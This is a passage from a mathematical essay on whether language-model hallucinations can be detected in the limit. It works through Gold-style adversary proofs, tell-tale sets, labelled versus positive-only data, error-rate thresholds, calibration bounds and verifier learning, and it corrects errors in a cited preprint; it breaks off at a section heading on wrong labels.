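The running example is the collection containing N and all the initial segments {1,...,n}. N has no tell-tale set in this collection, so by the theorem no detector succeeds for the collection. A direct proof adapts Gold's adversary to the detector's task, without using either conversion. This proof is not from Karbasi and colleagues' paper.

Let G = N as before, so the correct output is 1 if K is N and 0 if K is any initial segment. For any detector, the adversary shows the number 1 repeatedly until the detector outputs 0. It then does the same with 2, then 3, and so on.

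Suppose the detector stops outputting 0 at some stage, so the adversary repeats a number n forever. The stream then enumerates {1,...,n}. The model hallucinates because it can output n + 1, but the detector fails because it outputs 1 at every step from then on.

If instead every stage ends, the stream enumerates all of N. The model then does not hallucinate, but the detector outputs 0 once in every stage, and so infinitely often, which means it fails in this case too. As in Gold's proof, the adversary can plan the whole stream before play begins.

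A plausible rule for this collection is to output 0 whenever the largest number in the stream hasn't grown for ten steps, and 1 otherwise. This rule succeeds on every initial segment. Against this adversary, it outputs 0 after ten repetitions of each number and returns to 1 when the next number appears, so it never stops switching. A different rule could wait ten steps the first time, twenty the second and forty the third, but the adversary would repeat each number for longer, and the detector's errors would become rarer without ever stopping.

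The proof uses only one output set, G = N, and still works if the detector knows this from the start, so a complete list of everything the model can produce would not help. The proof also works for any other infinite G, because an infinite set of numbers lies inside N but not inside any initial segment. The detector lacks information about K. The weights of a real model might contain some evidence about which statements are true, since people trained it on text about the world. The game has no such link between G and K, because G can be any set regardless of K.

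The same proof works for every unidentifiable collection. Let L be a candidate with no tell-tale set, and let G = L. The adversary begins with any member of L. Since the statements shown so far are not a tell-tale set for L, some candidate L′ contains them all and is a proper subset of L. The adversary lists the members of L′ until the detector outputs 0. The detector must eventually do so, because the stream could enumerate L′, in which case a model with G = L would hallucinate. The adversary then shows the first member of L that has not yet appeared and repeats the process with a new L′. Every member of L eventually appears, so the stream enumerates L. When L is the target, the model never hallucinates, but the detector outputs 0 infinitely often.

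Detection can be impossible even when it is known that the model can output every number and that at most one of those numbers is false. This is the case when G is again N and the collection consists of N and every set N∖{k}, which lacks only the number k. The adversary holds back the number 1 and shows 2, 3, 4 and so on until the detector outputs 0. It then shows 1, holds back the smallest number that has not yet appeared, and continues in the same way. So no detector can determine in the limit whether the model can produce one falsehood or none. Yet Kalavasis and colleagues showed that a generator for this same collection can eventually avoid all errors while leaving out at most one unseen truth at each step.

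### The multiples do have a detector

In Example 1 of their preprint, Karbasi and colleagues say that no detector exists for the collection of multiples, and they kept this claim in the June 2025 revision. Their own theorem shows that the claim is wrong. A learner can identify the multiples by taking common divisors, so by the first conversion the collection has a detector, which is the one in the worked examples above.

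The multiples do illustrate the weaker point that a learner that discards candidates only when an example contradicts them can never discard N. Karbasi and colleagues correctly make this point in their proof to explain why the learner also needs the detector. But the failure of this method doesn't show that other methods must fail.

The error affects only the example, which neither conversion relies on. The initial segments together with N can replace the example, because N has a tell-tale set among the multiples but not among the initial segments.

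### What "most collections" can mean

In their abstract, Karbasi and colleagues conclude that detection from positive examples is impossible for "most collections of languages". The theorem gives an exact condition on a collection but does not establish how many collections meet it. Using "most" in a mathematical sense requires a way to measure collections, and the obvious measures do not support the phrase.

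Over an infinite domain, as many countable collections allow detection as don't. There are as many countable collections in total as there are real numbers. The collections with a single candidate, one for each subset of the domain, are already that numerous, and all of them allow detection. Adding any one further subset to the running example gives an unidentifiable collection, which doesn't allow detection, and there are equally many of these.

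If the candidates are drawn at random, almost every collection allows detection from true statements alone, which is the opposite of what the abstract suggests. Suppose a separate fair coin flip decides whether each statement belongs to each candidate. For any two candidates L_i and L_j, each statement has a 1/4 chance of belonging to L_j but not to L_i. The domain is infinite, so with probability 1 at least one statement does, and L_j is not a subset of L_i. There are only countably many pairs of candidates, so with probability 1 no candidate in the collection contains another. The empty set is then a tell-tale set for every candidate, so detection is possible.

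People don't choose hypotheses about the world at random, however, and the collections they study tend to have candidates nested inside one another. It is more defensible to read "most" as meaning that detection fails for many rich and natural collections, and that adding candidates to such a collection never makes detection possible. Detection is still possible for some other natural collections.

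| Collection | Is detection possible from positive examples? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any finite list of candidates | Yes | One missing member from each smaller candidate gives a tell-tale set |
| All finite subsets of the domain | Yes | Each finite set is its own tell-tale set |
| The multiples of i, for every i | Yes | {i} is a tell-tale set for the multiples of i |
| Candidates none of which contains another | Yes | The empty set is a tell-tale set for each |
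| All initial segments and N | No | N has no tell-tale set |
| N and every set N∖{k} | No | N has no tell-tale set |
| All regular languages | No | They include every finite language and some infinite ones |
| The theorems of the first n axioms for every n, and the theorems of all the axioms together | No | A finite set of theorems needs only finitely many axioms |

The last collection is built from an infinite list of axioms, none of which follows from the ones before it. Any finite set of theorems follows from the first n axioms for some n, so it can't be a tell-tale set for the theorems of the whole list. No detector can therefore work from correct statements alone if a statement counts as correct only when it follows from the accepted axioms and nobody knows how many axioms to accept.

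Ordinary factual truth falls under the row for candidates that don't contain one another. Suppose the domain includes the denial of every statement in it, and each candidate contains exactly one of each statement and its denial. This is a natural requirement on a complete hypothesis about which statements are true. If a candidate L were a proper subset of another candidate L′, some statement would belong to L′ but not to L, so L would contain its denial. L′ would then contain both the statement and its denial, which the requirement forbids. So no candidate contains another, and by the theorem, detection is possible from true statements alone.

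In the twin primes example, the number k stood for "there are at least k pairs of twin primes". Adding the denials, "there are fewer than k pairs", makes it possible to detect whether the model that affirms "at least k" for every k is hallucinating. A detector can output 1 until a statement of the form "there are fewer than k pairs" appears in the stream, and 0 from then on. If there are finitely many pairs, some such statement is true and must eventually appear, but if there are infinitely many, none ever does. The adversary's strategy now fails at its first stage, because a stream that repeats "there is at least one pair" forever no longer enumerates all the truths, which would include "there are fewer than two pairs" if there were exactly one pair.

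So the impossibility depends on how one models correctness. It can hold if the domain has no denials, for example if the statements are function names and the correct ones are those in a particular software library. It can also hold if "correct" means provable from given axioms or supported by given documents, because a statement and its denial can then both fall outside K. If either the statement or its denial is correct in every case, the impossibility no longer holds, at least in the limit.

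This way around the impossibility result helps less in practice than it seems to, because the stream must eventually contain every true denial, and people seldom write denials down. For example, few texts list function names that a software library lacks, though its manual lists the ones it has. A stream with all the true denials would in effect be a labelled enumeration, because the denial of each false statement would eventually appear and mark that statement as false.

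## April to June 2025: labelled false statements make detection possible

A labelled enumeration makes denials unnecessary, because every false statement eventually appears in it with the label 0. Karbasi and colleagues show in Theorem 2.3 that, given such an enumeration, hallucinations can be detected in the limit for every countable collection.

The theorem follows from two earlier results. Gold's rule for labelled data identifies K in every countable collection, and the first conversion turns any learner that identifies K into a detector. Karbasi and colleagues use a much simpler detector that works without identifying K.

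### The detector and its proof

At step t, the detector queries whether the model can produce each statement labelled 0 so far. If the model can produce at least one, the detector outputs 0, for "hallucination". Otherwise it outputs 1.

- If G is a subset of K, no false statement belongs to G. Every query about a statement labelled 0 gets the reply no, so the detector outputs 1 at every step, including the first.
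- If G is not a subset of K, it contains some false statement x. The stream covers the whole domain, so x appears at some step m with the label 0. The query about x gets the reply yes, and the detector outputs 0 at step m and at every later step.

The detector needs at most one new query per step, since G is fixed and the earlier replies still hold.

### The error in the April version

The April 2025 preprint stated the same theorem, but its detector compared the model with both kinds of label. The detector output 0 unless G contained every statement labelled 1 and no statement labelled 0. This tests whether G equals K, whereas the question is whether G is a subset of K.

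Let K be the even numbers and G the multiples of 4, so everything the model can produce is true. When the labelled example "2, true" arrives, the April detector finds that the model can't produce 2 and outputs 0 from then on. The table compares the two detectors on this model and also shows the corrected one on a second model, which can produce 9 and the multiples of 4.

| Step | Statement | Label | April detector, multiples of 4 | June detector, multiples of 4 | June detector, multiples of 4 and 9 |
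|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The April detector fails on every model that produces only truths but leaves some out. In the limit, it outputs 0 unless the model's set of outputs, G, is exactly the set of truths, K. No real model can produce every truth, so for real models this is the same as the trivial rule of always outputting 0.

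In the June revision, the detector checks only the statements labelled 0. Karbasi and colleagues thank Evgenios Kornaropoulos for pointing out the error and helping to correct it. The theorem was true despite the error, since it can also be proved using Gold's rule.

### What a guess of 0 or 1 is worth

The corrected detector uses neither the positive examples nor the collection. It would work unchanged if K could be any subset of the domain, even though an infinite domain has too many subsets to list. Even with labels, no learner could identify every such K, because each guess depends on a finite sequence of labelled statements and there are only countably many such sequences. The first theorem's result depends on how rich the collection is, while the second's depends only on the false statements appearing in the stream.

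The detector guesses 0 only when it has found a statement that is labelled 0 and that the model can produce. This guess is always correct, and the detector never changes it. A guess of 1 means only that the model can produce none of the statements labelled false so far. If the model's only false output is the number 9, the adversary can withhold 9 until step 1,000,000, and the detector is wrong at all 999,999 earlier steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Formal Learning Theory* defines three measures of how efficiently a method reaches the truth: the time until it settles, the number of errors, and the number of times it changes its guess. This detector changes its guess at most once, but its errors and settling time have no bound.

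More labels would not guarantee that a guess of 1 is correct. Suppose a detector is given the fact that K is the set of even numbers. If the model produces only even numbers, the detector must output 1 after finitely many queries. A second model could give the same replies to those queries but also be able to produce one odd number that the detector hasn't queried. The detector would output 1 for this model too, and would later have to withdraw that guess. So even with complete information about K, a detector can't certify that a model with infinitely many possible outputs is free of hallucination, because it can examine the model only one statement at a time. The same argument shows that no detector can succeed on every model without ever changing its guess.

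*Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (2026) studies when a generator can certify that it is safe to stop training. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game never requires this. The paper notes that certification requires stability, since a learner that can determine it has succeeded can freeze its output. Stability is not enough to certify detection, because the corrected detector's guess always freezes, but nobody can tell that it has if it freezes at 1.

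### Refuting a claim about every output

"G is a subset of K" is a claim about every output of the model. It has the same form as "all ravens are black", the opening example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002). The entry calls a hypothesis *refutable* if a finite amount of evidence would contradict it whenever it is false, and *verifiable* if a finite amount of evidence would entail it whenever it is true. The raven hypothesis is refutable, because one white raven contradicts it. It isn't verifiable, because the next raven may be white no matter how many black ones have been seen. A reliable method is to conjecture, after the first black raven, that all ravens are black, and to drop the conjecture only when a raven of another colour appears. The corrected detector similarly treats G as a subset of K until a labelled falsehood is found to belong to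 G.

A positive example alone can't show that a model hallucinates. If the model can produce the statement, the example confirms only one of possibly infinitely many outputs. If the model can't produce it, the example has no direct bearing on whether the model's outputs are true. A positive example can count against a model only when combined with facts about the collection. For instance, if every candidate in the collection contains exactly one of each statement and its denial, the true statement "there are at least 100 pairs of twin primes" shows that any model able to produce "there are fewer than 100" hallucinates.

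On a labelled stream, "no hallucination" means that no member of G ever appears with the label 0, and a single such appearance refutes it. On an unlabelled stream, it means that every member of G eventually appears. Without further information from the collection, no finite part of the stream can refute this, or confirm it if G is infinite.

The encyclopedia entry states this precisely as a theorem and refers to Kevin Kelly's 1996 book for the proof. A method can settle on the right hypothesis, whichever it is, exactly when each hypothesis is a finite or countable list of refutable claims joined by "or". With labels, "no hallucination" is refutable, so it is a list of one. "Hallucination" is the list "a member of G has the label 0 at step 1, or at step 2, or at step 3" and so on, and each claim can be settled by looking at that step. Both hypotheses therefore have the required form for every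 collection.

Without labels, "hallucination" still has that form, as the list of claims "x belongs to G and never appears", one for each statement x. "No hallucination" can also be written in that form if every candidate L_i has a tell-tale set T_i. It then means that for some i and t, G lies inside L_i, all of T_i has appeared by step t, and no example ever falls outside L_i. The claim for each i and t is refutable. If some candidate has no tell-tale set, the first theorem implies that "no hallucination" cannot be written in this form.

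### Negative examples without positive ones

Since the corrected detector ignores positive examples, it would work just as well on a stream of only false statements. Identification would not work as well on such a stream. Shinohara (1985) observed in *Inductive Inference from Negative Data* that learning K from false statements alone is the same as learning the complement of K from positive examples, so Angluin's condition applies to the complements. He then proved that the collection of all nonempty finite sets can be identified from positive examples but not from negative ones.

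Let K be a finite set of true statements and T any finite set of false ones. Infinitely many statements are false, so at least one of them, x, is not in T. Adding x to K gives another finite candidate, and every statement in T is false for it too. So no finite set of falsehoods rules out all the candidates slightly larger than K, and the complement of K has no tell-tale set.

The running example is the other way round. From negative examples alone, a learner can name {1,...,m − 1}, where m is the smallest number labelled false so far, and can name N as long as no false number has appeared. (If K is N there are no false statements to show, and the stream consists of pauses.)

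| Collection | Identification or detection from positive examples | Identification from negative examples alone | Detection from negative examples alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nonempty finite sets | Yes | No | Yes |
| All initial segments and N | No | Yes | Yes |
| The multiples of i, for every i | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All regular languages | No | No | Yes |

The multiples are identifiable from negative examples because every wrong candidate L_j that comes before the target L_i contains the number j, which is false because it is not in L_i. The regular languages are not identifiable from positive examples alone or from negative examples alone, because the complement of a regular language is also regular.

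The equivalence between detection and identification is therefore specific to positive data. In the second conversion, the learner needed the examples to rule out candidates that lacked some truth, and the detector to rule out candidates that contained some falsehood. When the stream contains only falsehoods, the examples and the detector both rule out candidates that contain a falsehood, and neither rules out candidates that lack some truth.

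### The assumption that every falsehood arrives

The requirement that the labelled stream be complete comes from Gold. *Learning from Informants* (2018) describes his informant as complete in the limit. Researchers in language acquisition have long considered this requirement too demanding. In *Negative Data in Learning Languages*, Jain and Kinber (2007) consider it unrealistic to expect children to receive all the negative data, though some of the studies they cite found that children received more than positive examples.

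The assumption is even stronger for statements about the world, because somebody has to label every statement correctly, including those that nobody knows how to settle. In the twin primes example, the stream must eventually label "there are at least k pairs" for every k. If there are only finitely many pairs, one of these labels is a 0, and that label alone would settle the open question of whether there are infinitely many. The theorem assumes a labeller who is never wrong about any statement, and the detector adds the comparison with the model.

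The detector needs at least one of a model's false outputs to appear with its label, but it doesn't need full coverage to be right about that model. If the labellers check only statements about geography and a model's errors are all about law, the detector outputs 1 forever, which is right about the labelled statements but wrong about the model. The encyclopedia entry has a similar caveat about ravens: some white ones might remain hidden forever, and "all ravens are black" would still be right about the ravens that people observe.

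This is because the detector only looks statements up in a list of known errors, so it can't recognise a false statement that nobody has labelled, however closely it resembles the ones on the list. The detector built from Gold's rule does generalise. For example, suppose each candidate Lᵢ is the set of multiples of i, K is the multiples of 6, and the stream begins with 1, 2, 3 and 4 labelled false and 12 labelled true. The first candidate that agrees with all five labels is L₆. If the model can produce the multiples of 6 and also 8, this detector outputs 0 from step 8 at the latest, while the corrected detector has to wait for the label for 8, which could arrive a million steps later.

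Generalising brings back the risk of false alarms. If the stream instead began with 1, 2 and 3 labelled false, 12 labelled true, and 5 and 7 labelled false, the first candidate to agree with the labels would be L₄, the multiples of 4. Because 6 is not a multiple of 4, the detector built from Gold's rule would wrongly output 0 at step 6 on a model that produces only multiples of 6. Both detectors satisfy the definition of success, which depends only on what happens in the limit. A practical detector has to judge new statements, so it needs a kind of generalisation that the proof of Theorem 2.3 does not use.

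### How many negative examples

Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples and how much computation reliable detection needs. They also ask whether detection still works when some labels are wrong, whether other forms of feedback could replace labels, and whether a detector could at least determine if the density of hallucinations exceeds some threshold.

The number of examples needed depends heavily on who chooses them. The corrected detector needs only one negative example if it is a false statement that the model can produce, but choosing that example requires already knowing one of the model's errors. An adversary can put any finite number of irrelevant falsehoods before a useful example.

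Results on identification show a similar gap. Jain and Kinber report a theorem of Baliga, Case and Jain that adding two carefully chosen negative examples to the positive ones lets a single learner identify every language whose members a program can list. This works because the two examples can encode a description of the target language. Jain and Kinber also report Shinohara's result that adding a fixed number n of arbitrary negative examples does not make any more collections identifiable, provided every language in the collection leaves out at least n statements.

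The reason is that a learner can find n negative examples in the limit from positive ones. It takes the first n statements in a listing of the domain that have not yet appeared in the stream. Some may be true at first, but each true statement is replaced when it appears in the stream, and after finitely many changes all n are false. A detector that needs positive examples and n arbitrary negative ones can likewise use these statements as its negative examples, restarting whenever they change. It would then succeed from positive examples alone, which the first theorem allows only for identifiable collections. So under the same proviso, no fixed number of arbitrary negative examples makes detection possible for a collection that is not identifiable.

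Suppose labelled statements arrive as independent random draws, and let q be the probability that a draw is a false statement that the model can produce. The corrected detector is still wrong after t draws with probability (1 − q)^t, so finding an error with 95% probability takes about 3/q draws, or about 3,000 if q is one in a thousand and three million if q is one in a million. Because q depends on which statements the labellers come across, a model that often repeats one obscure falsehood can still have a tiny q. If the labellers draw their statements from the model's own answers, q is the share of those answers that are false.

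## What changes when less is asked of the detector

In Karbasi and colleagues' game, every statement is clearly true or false, the examples contain no errors, the detector has unlimited computing power, and there are no prompts. They take the failure of detection under these favourable conditions as a strong indication that detection is even harder in practice.

This reasoning works for assumptions that make the game easier for the detector than it is in practice. An adversary who is allowed to put false statements in the examples can also leave them out, and a detector that works within a time limit also works without one. An impossibility proved for clean data and unlimited computation therefore still holds when the examples contain false statements and computation is limited. Other assumptions make the game harder for the detector than it is in practice, and an impossibility that depends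 on them may not hold in a more realistic setting.

| Assumption in the game | Usual situation in practice | Effect on the detector's task |
|---|---|---|
| Every statement is true or false | Some statements are vague or disputed | Easier |
| Every example is true | Training text contains errors | Easier |
| No limit on computation or time | Both are limited | Easier |
| Exact replies about what the model can produce | People see only samples of its output | Easier |
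| No prompts | Answers depend on prompts | Little difference |
| An adversary orders the examples | Text arrives in something closer to random order | Harder |
| G can be any set, whatever K is | Models learn from text about the world | Harder |
| One false statement among infinitely many counts as failure | Users accept a low error rate | Harder |

Prompts make little difference because a prompt and its answer can form a single statement. The domain of these pairs is still countable, so both theorems apply unchanged.

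### Finitely many possible outputs

A detector can succeed on any finite G, as it can on a single statement, using only positive examples. It does this by outputting 0 until every member of G has appeared among the examples, and 1 from then on.

A maximum output length makes G finite. A model that chooses from 100,000 tokens and stops after at most 1,000 of them has about 10^5000 possible outputs. Taken literally, the impossibility theorem doesn't apply to any model with such a limit. Karbasi and colleagues do not draw this conclusion in their paper.

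The conclusion is of little practical use without a bound on how much data the detector needs. In the twin primes example, a length limit means that the model can state "there are at least k pairs" only up to some enormous k. A detector that waits for the last of these statements to appear eventually settles on the right answer, but far too late for anyone to use it. Until then, it wrongly flags a truthful model as hallucinating.

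Even small cases can need many examples. Suppose a model can produce a million statements, all true, and the examples are uniform random draws from the same million. The detector needs about 14.4 million draws on average to see them all, because the last few take so long to turn up. If one statement instead has a one-in-a-billion chance of being drawn, that statement alone takes a billion draws on average to appear.

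The same rule would work for an infinite G if the detector knew a finite list of statements that included at least one hallucination from every model that hallucinates. The detector could then check the list and ignore the rest of G. Engineers who judge a model by a fixed set of test questions rely on a weaker version of this assumption. No such list exists in the game, because G can be any set.

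### A tolerated share of errors

Users may not mind one false statement among infinitely many, so a detector might only need to decide whether the density of hallucinations exceeds some threshold c above 0. Karbasi and colleagues left this question open. A variant of the running example shows that for some collections no detector can do even this.

The density of errors is the share of false statements among the first m members of G, in the limit as m grows. Suppose G = N, and the candidates for K are N and, for each n, the set E_n of all even numbers and the first n odd numbers. If K = N, the density is 0. If K = E_n, all but n of the odd numbers are false, so the density is one half. The detector now only has to output 1 if the density is 0, and output 0 if the density is one half.

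The adversary shows 1 and then the even numbers 2, 4, 6 and so on until the detector outputs 0. It then shows 3 and at least one more even number, continuing through the even numbers until the detector outputs 0 again. It repeats this with 5, 7 and the other odd numbers. If the detector ever stops outputting 0, the stream enumerates some E_n, and the detector wrongly outputs 1 from then on. Otherwise the stream enumerates N, and the detector outputs 0 infinitely often even though the model makes no errors.

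A higher threshold doesn't help. If the powers of 2 replace the even numbers, and all other numbers replace the odd ones, the density is either 0 or 1. The same adversary then prevents any detector from distinguishing a model whose outputs are all true from one whose outputs are almost all false.

Letting the detector make infinitely many wrong guesses, provided they are rare, doesn't help either. At each stage, the adversary can wait until more than half of all the guesses so far are 0. If K is E_n, any detector that is wrong less than half the time in the long run must eventually meet this condition. If every stage ends, K is N, and more than half of the guesses so far are wrong at infinitely many steps. So no detector can keep its long-run share of wrong guesses below one half for every target, and a detector that alternates between 0 and 1 without looking at the data already achieves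 one half.

Two papers allow a generator, rather than a detector, to make infinitely many errors. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, require only that errors make up at most a share β of the generator's steps in the long run. For every β above 0, they construct a collection from which some algorithm can generate at error rate β but none can at a lower rate. These collections are all uncountable, because Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm generates from every countable collection with finitely many errors. Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, show that when the adversary permanently withholds a large part of the target language, allowing errors at a vanishing rate can let a generator cover more of the language. Neither result shows whether a detector can measure an error rate.

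Strauss and colleagues also point out that an error rate over an infinite set is undefined until someone chooses a probability distribution. The density used above depends on the order of the list. If the list had ten even numbers before each odd one, the density for E_n would be 1/11 instead of 1/2.

A language model's natural distribution is how often it produces each output. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala note in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a model that gives every string a positive probability must hallucinate with positive probability, so what matters is how often it hallucinates. Detection becomes possible when this rate is measured under the natural distribution and compared with a threshold.

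Let P(x) be the probability that the model produces x, and suppose that the detector can look up P(x) for any statement. Let r be the model's error rate, the total probability of its false outputs. At each step the detector adds up the probabilities of the distinct true statements it has seen:

$$S_t = \sum_{x \in \{w_1,\dots,w_t\}} P(x).$$

The detector outputs 1 if S_t is at least 1 − c, and 0 otherwise. Since every true statement eventually appears, S_t rises towards 1 − r. It eventually passes 1 − c and stays above it if r is below c, but never reaches 1 − c if r is above c. So for every collection, the detector determines in the limit whether the error rate is above or below c, from positive examples alone. It can fail only when r equals c. For c = 0, that means a model that never hallucinates, so this argument doesn't contradict the first theorem.

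For example, suppose the model produces the number k with probability 2^{-k}, and c is 1%. If K = {1,...,6}, the error rate is 1/64, or about 1.6%, and the output is always 0. If K = N, the output is 1 once the numbers 1 to 7 have appeared, even if the adversary still withholds larger numbers, because all the larger numbers together have a probability of only 1/128, or about 0.8%.

This argument is not in Karbasi and colleagues' paper either, and it also requires a lot of data. A model that answers in whole paragraphs gives each paragraph a tiny probability, and most of its true paragraphs will never appear in any stream of examples. So S_t would stay close to 0, and the detector would keep reporting too many errors.

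### Examples in random order

Karbasi and colleagues say that their results carry over to randomly generated data, citing techniques from Kalavasis and colleagues. Kalavasis and colleagues used these techniques to prove that, for identification with random examples, a learner's probability of error can fall to zero only if the collection is identifiable in Gold's sense.

Suppose that some detector's probability of error falls to zero for every target, every output set and every distribution of the examples. The conversion from a detector to a learner also works with random examples. Let L_z again be the first candidate equal to K. Once t is at least z, the learner can err only if an earlier candidate that lacks some truth still fits the examples, or if the detector errs on one of the first z candidates. There are finitely many such events, and the probability of each falls to zero, so the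 learner's probability of error does too. The collection must then be identifiable.

In the other direction, the detector built from a learner checks more and more statements against the learner's current guess. After some finite step, the detector can be wrong only when the learner is wrong, so its probability of error also falls to zero.

Detection therefore remains impossible even when an adversary doesn't control the order, provided the detector doesn't know the distribution that goes with each candidate. Knowing these distributions would make identification possible, and therefore detection too.

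Karbasi and colleagues' inference from the game to practice thus still holds when the order is random, but not when output length is limited or some error rate is tolerated under the model's own distribution. Those two changes make detection possible in the limit, but it remains difficult with a realistic amount of data.

### Why labels may not generalise

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) studies what a model can learn from a finite amount of data. The paper divides a finite set of plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. A base model, which has had no training on feedback, learns from valid statements only. It then produces each statement x with probability p̂(x), and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to E.

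They relate this to a classification task, "Is it valid?". Half of the examples are valid statements from the training distribution, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any base model can serve as a classifier that accepts x if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. If err_iiv is the share of examples that this classifier gets wrong, then

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

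The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The term δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and the total that the training distribution gives to them. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after ordinary training on text, because otherwise simply rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its fit to the training data.

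The inequality follows from adding up the classifier's two kinds of mistake.

- *Accepting errors.* Each error that the classifier accepts has a probability above 1/|E| under the model. The share of E that it accepts is therefore at most the probability that the model gives to those accepted errors.
- *Rejecting valid statements.* The share of valid examples that the classifier rejects is at most the model's total probability on all rejected statements, plus δ. That total consists of the probability of the rejected errors and the probability of the rejected valid statements, which is at most |V|/|E|.

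Each kind of example makes up half of the task, so the two shares add up to 2·err_iiv, which is at most err + |V|/|E| + δ.

Suppose the training data don't include a person's birthday and the model, which must name a date, gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. One date is valid and 364 are errors. Since 1/365 is less than 1/364, the classifier rejects every date. It therefore misclassifies all the valid examples and none of the errors, so err_iiv is 1/2. The miscalibration δ is 0 because the classifier accepts no statements. The inequality then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The true rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

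This seems to reverse the earlier result that, in the limit, generating true statements is easier than detecting false ones. Here, generating valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. The difference comes from calibration. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator may produce only a small subset of the true statements, but a base model that always produced the same true statement would usually be poorly calibrated, with a δ close to 1. Kalai and colleagues therefore hold that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. For example, a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never hallucinates.

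Labelled data also has a limit in the classification task. Suppose birthdays are random and independent, and a classifier has seen millions of labelled statements about other people but none about a certain person. For that person, every date is as likely to appear in a valid example as in an error, so the classifier can do no better than a coin flip.

Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the error rate of base models. Let N now be the number of training examples, and let sr be the number of prompts that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N. For arbitrary facts of this kind, with probability at least 99%,

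$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to prompt c. The facts that appear once serve as an estimate of how many never appear at all. If 20% of the training examples are birthdays mentioned only once, a perfectly calibrated model errs on roughly 20% of birthday questions or more, provided N is large. With a million examples the corrections are substantial, and the guaranteed error rate is only about 7.7%. With a hundred million it is about 18%.

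These results are consistent with the theorem that labels make detection possible for every countable collection, because a labelled enumeration eventually covers every date for every person. But when facts follow no pattern, a label for one person's birthday settles at most the 365 statements about that person, so a detector can succeed only if the labels cover every person.

### The cost of learning a verifier

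Other kinds of truth follow patterns, so a detector can learn to judge statements it hasn't seen. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies programs that check step-by-step solutions and report the first faulty step. The learner starts with a finite list H of candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect. It receives solutions drawn at random from some distribution, each labeled as correct or with its first faulty step. It then picks any candidate that agrees with all the labels.

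A candidate with an error rate of at least ε agrees with m random labels with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. Adding this up over all the candidates shows that

$$m = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln |H| + \ln \frac{1}{\alpha}\right)$$

labelled solutions are enough for an error rate of at most ε, with confidence 1 − α. For a million candidates, an error rate of 0.1% and 95% confidence, this comes to about 16,800 labelled solutions.

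The guarantee covers only new solutions from the same distribution. If a model rewrites each rejected solution until the verifier accepts it, the results no longer come from that distribution, and the verifier's error rate on them could be much higher. Balcan and colleagues therefore also consider a stricter goal, that for most problems the verifier accepts no faulty solution from any source.

For this stricter goal, the number of training problems needed depends on whether the learner gets negative examples. If each problem has only a few correct solutions and the learner receives them all, any departure from them serves as a negative example without anyone labelling it. In that case, the number of problems needed again grows only logarithmically with |H|.

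If the learner instead receives one random correct solution for each problem, it has only positive examples. It can still avoid ever accepting a faulty solution by accepting a solution only when every candidate that fits the data accepts it. However, it may need a number of examples proportional to |H| before it accepts most correct solutions.

Balcan and colleagues prove that no method avoids this limitation in general. They divide all possible solutions into |H| groups and let each candidate reject exactly one group. A correct solution then rules out only the candidate that rejects its group. With a million candidates and 250,000 correct solutions to learn from, any verifier that accepts at least half of correct solutions has at least a one in three chance of accepting a faulty one. By contrast, a single solution labelled as faulty would identify the right candidate.

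In some classes, positive examples are nearly as good as labelled ones. Suppose there are n axioms, and each candidate verifier accepts the solutions that use only axioms from a particular subset. The learner can accept any solution that uses only axioms it has already seen in correct solutions. The number of examples it needs grows with n, even though there are 2^n candidates. More generally, the number grows with the logarithm of |H| for every finite class H in which, for any two candidates, some candidate accepts exactly the solutions they both accept.

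For finite classes, the contrast between the two theorems therefore becomes a difference in how many examples the detector needs. Detection from correct examples alone is always possible, but in the worst case it takes about as many examples as there are candidates. With negative examples, the logarithm of that number is enough.

### Checking a sample of answers

Estimating how often a fixed model errs is easier than learning to recognise its errors. Suppose people label a random sample of the model's answers and find no false ones. By the earlier calculation for verifiers, with one candidate instead of a million, 2,995 answers are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%. If the sample contains one error, the same conclusion takes about 4,700 answers. With no errors, 299 answers are enough for a bound of 1%.

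The calculation doesn't depend on how many outputs the model has or whether the facts follow a pattern, because the labellers determine whether each answer in the sample is true. It assumes that every label is correct. The bound holds only for the model that produced the sample and for the same mix of prompts, so a retrained model needs a new sample. The bound also doesn't identify which unlabelled answers are false. A model that gives a million answers a day could meet the 0.1% bound and still produce nearly a thousand false ones.

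## Feedback that is noisy, partial or given in pairs

In the labelled game every label is correct, and every false statement eventually gets one. Karbasi and colleagues left open what happens with weaker feedback. Most of the work since is about identifying K or generating from it, so applying the results to detection requires a further argument.

Half of that argument applies here unchanged, because the detector built from a learner uses only the learner's guesses and its own queries to G. Any data that permit identification therefore also permit detection. The proof of the converse also used positive examples, so each kind of data needs a new proof.

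Many cases depend on whether the rules allow the same stream for two different targets. If they do, some statement belongs to one target but not the other. A model that can produce only that statement hallucinates under one target and not under the other, but the detector gets the same data and the same replies in both cases, so it fails in one of them. A shared stream therefore rules out detection as well as identification. It does not necessarily rule out generation, because a generator can produce statements that belong to both targets.

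### Wrong labels

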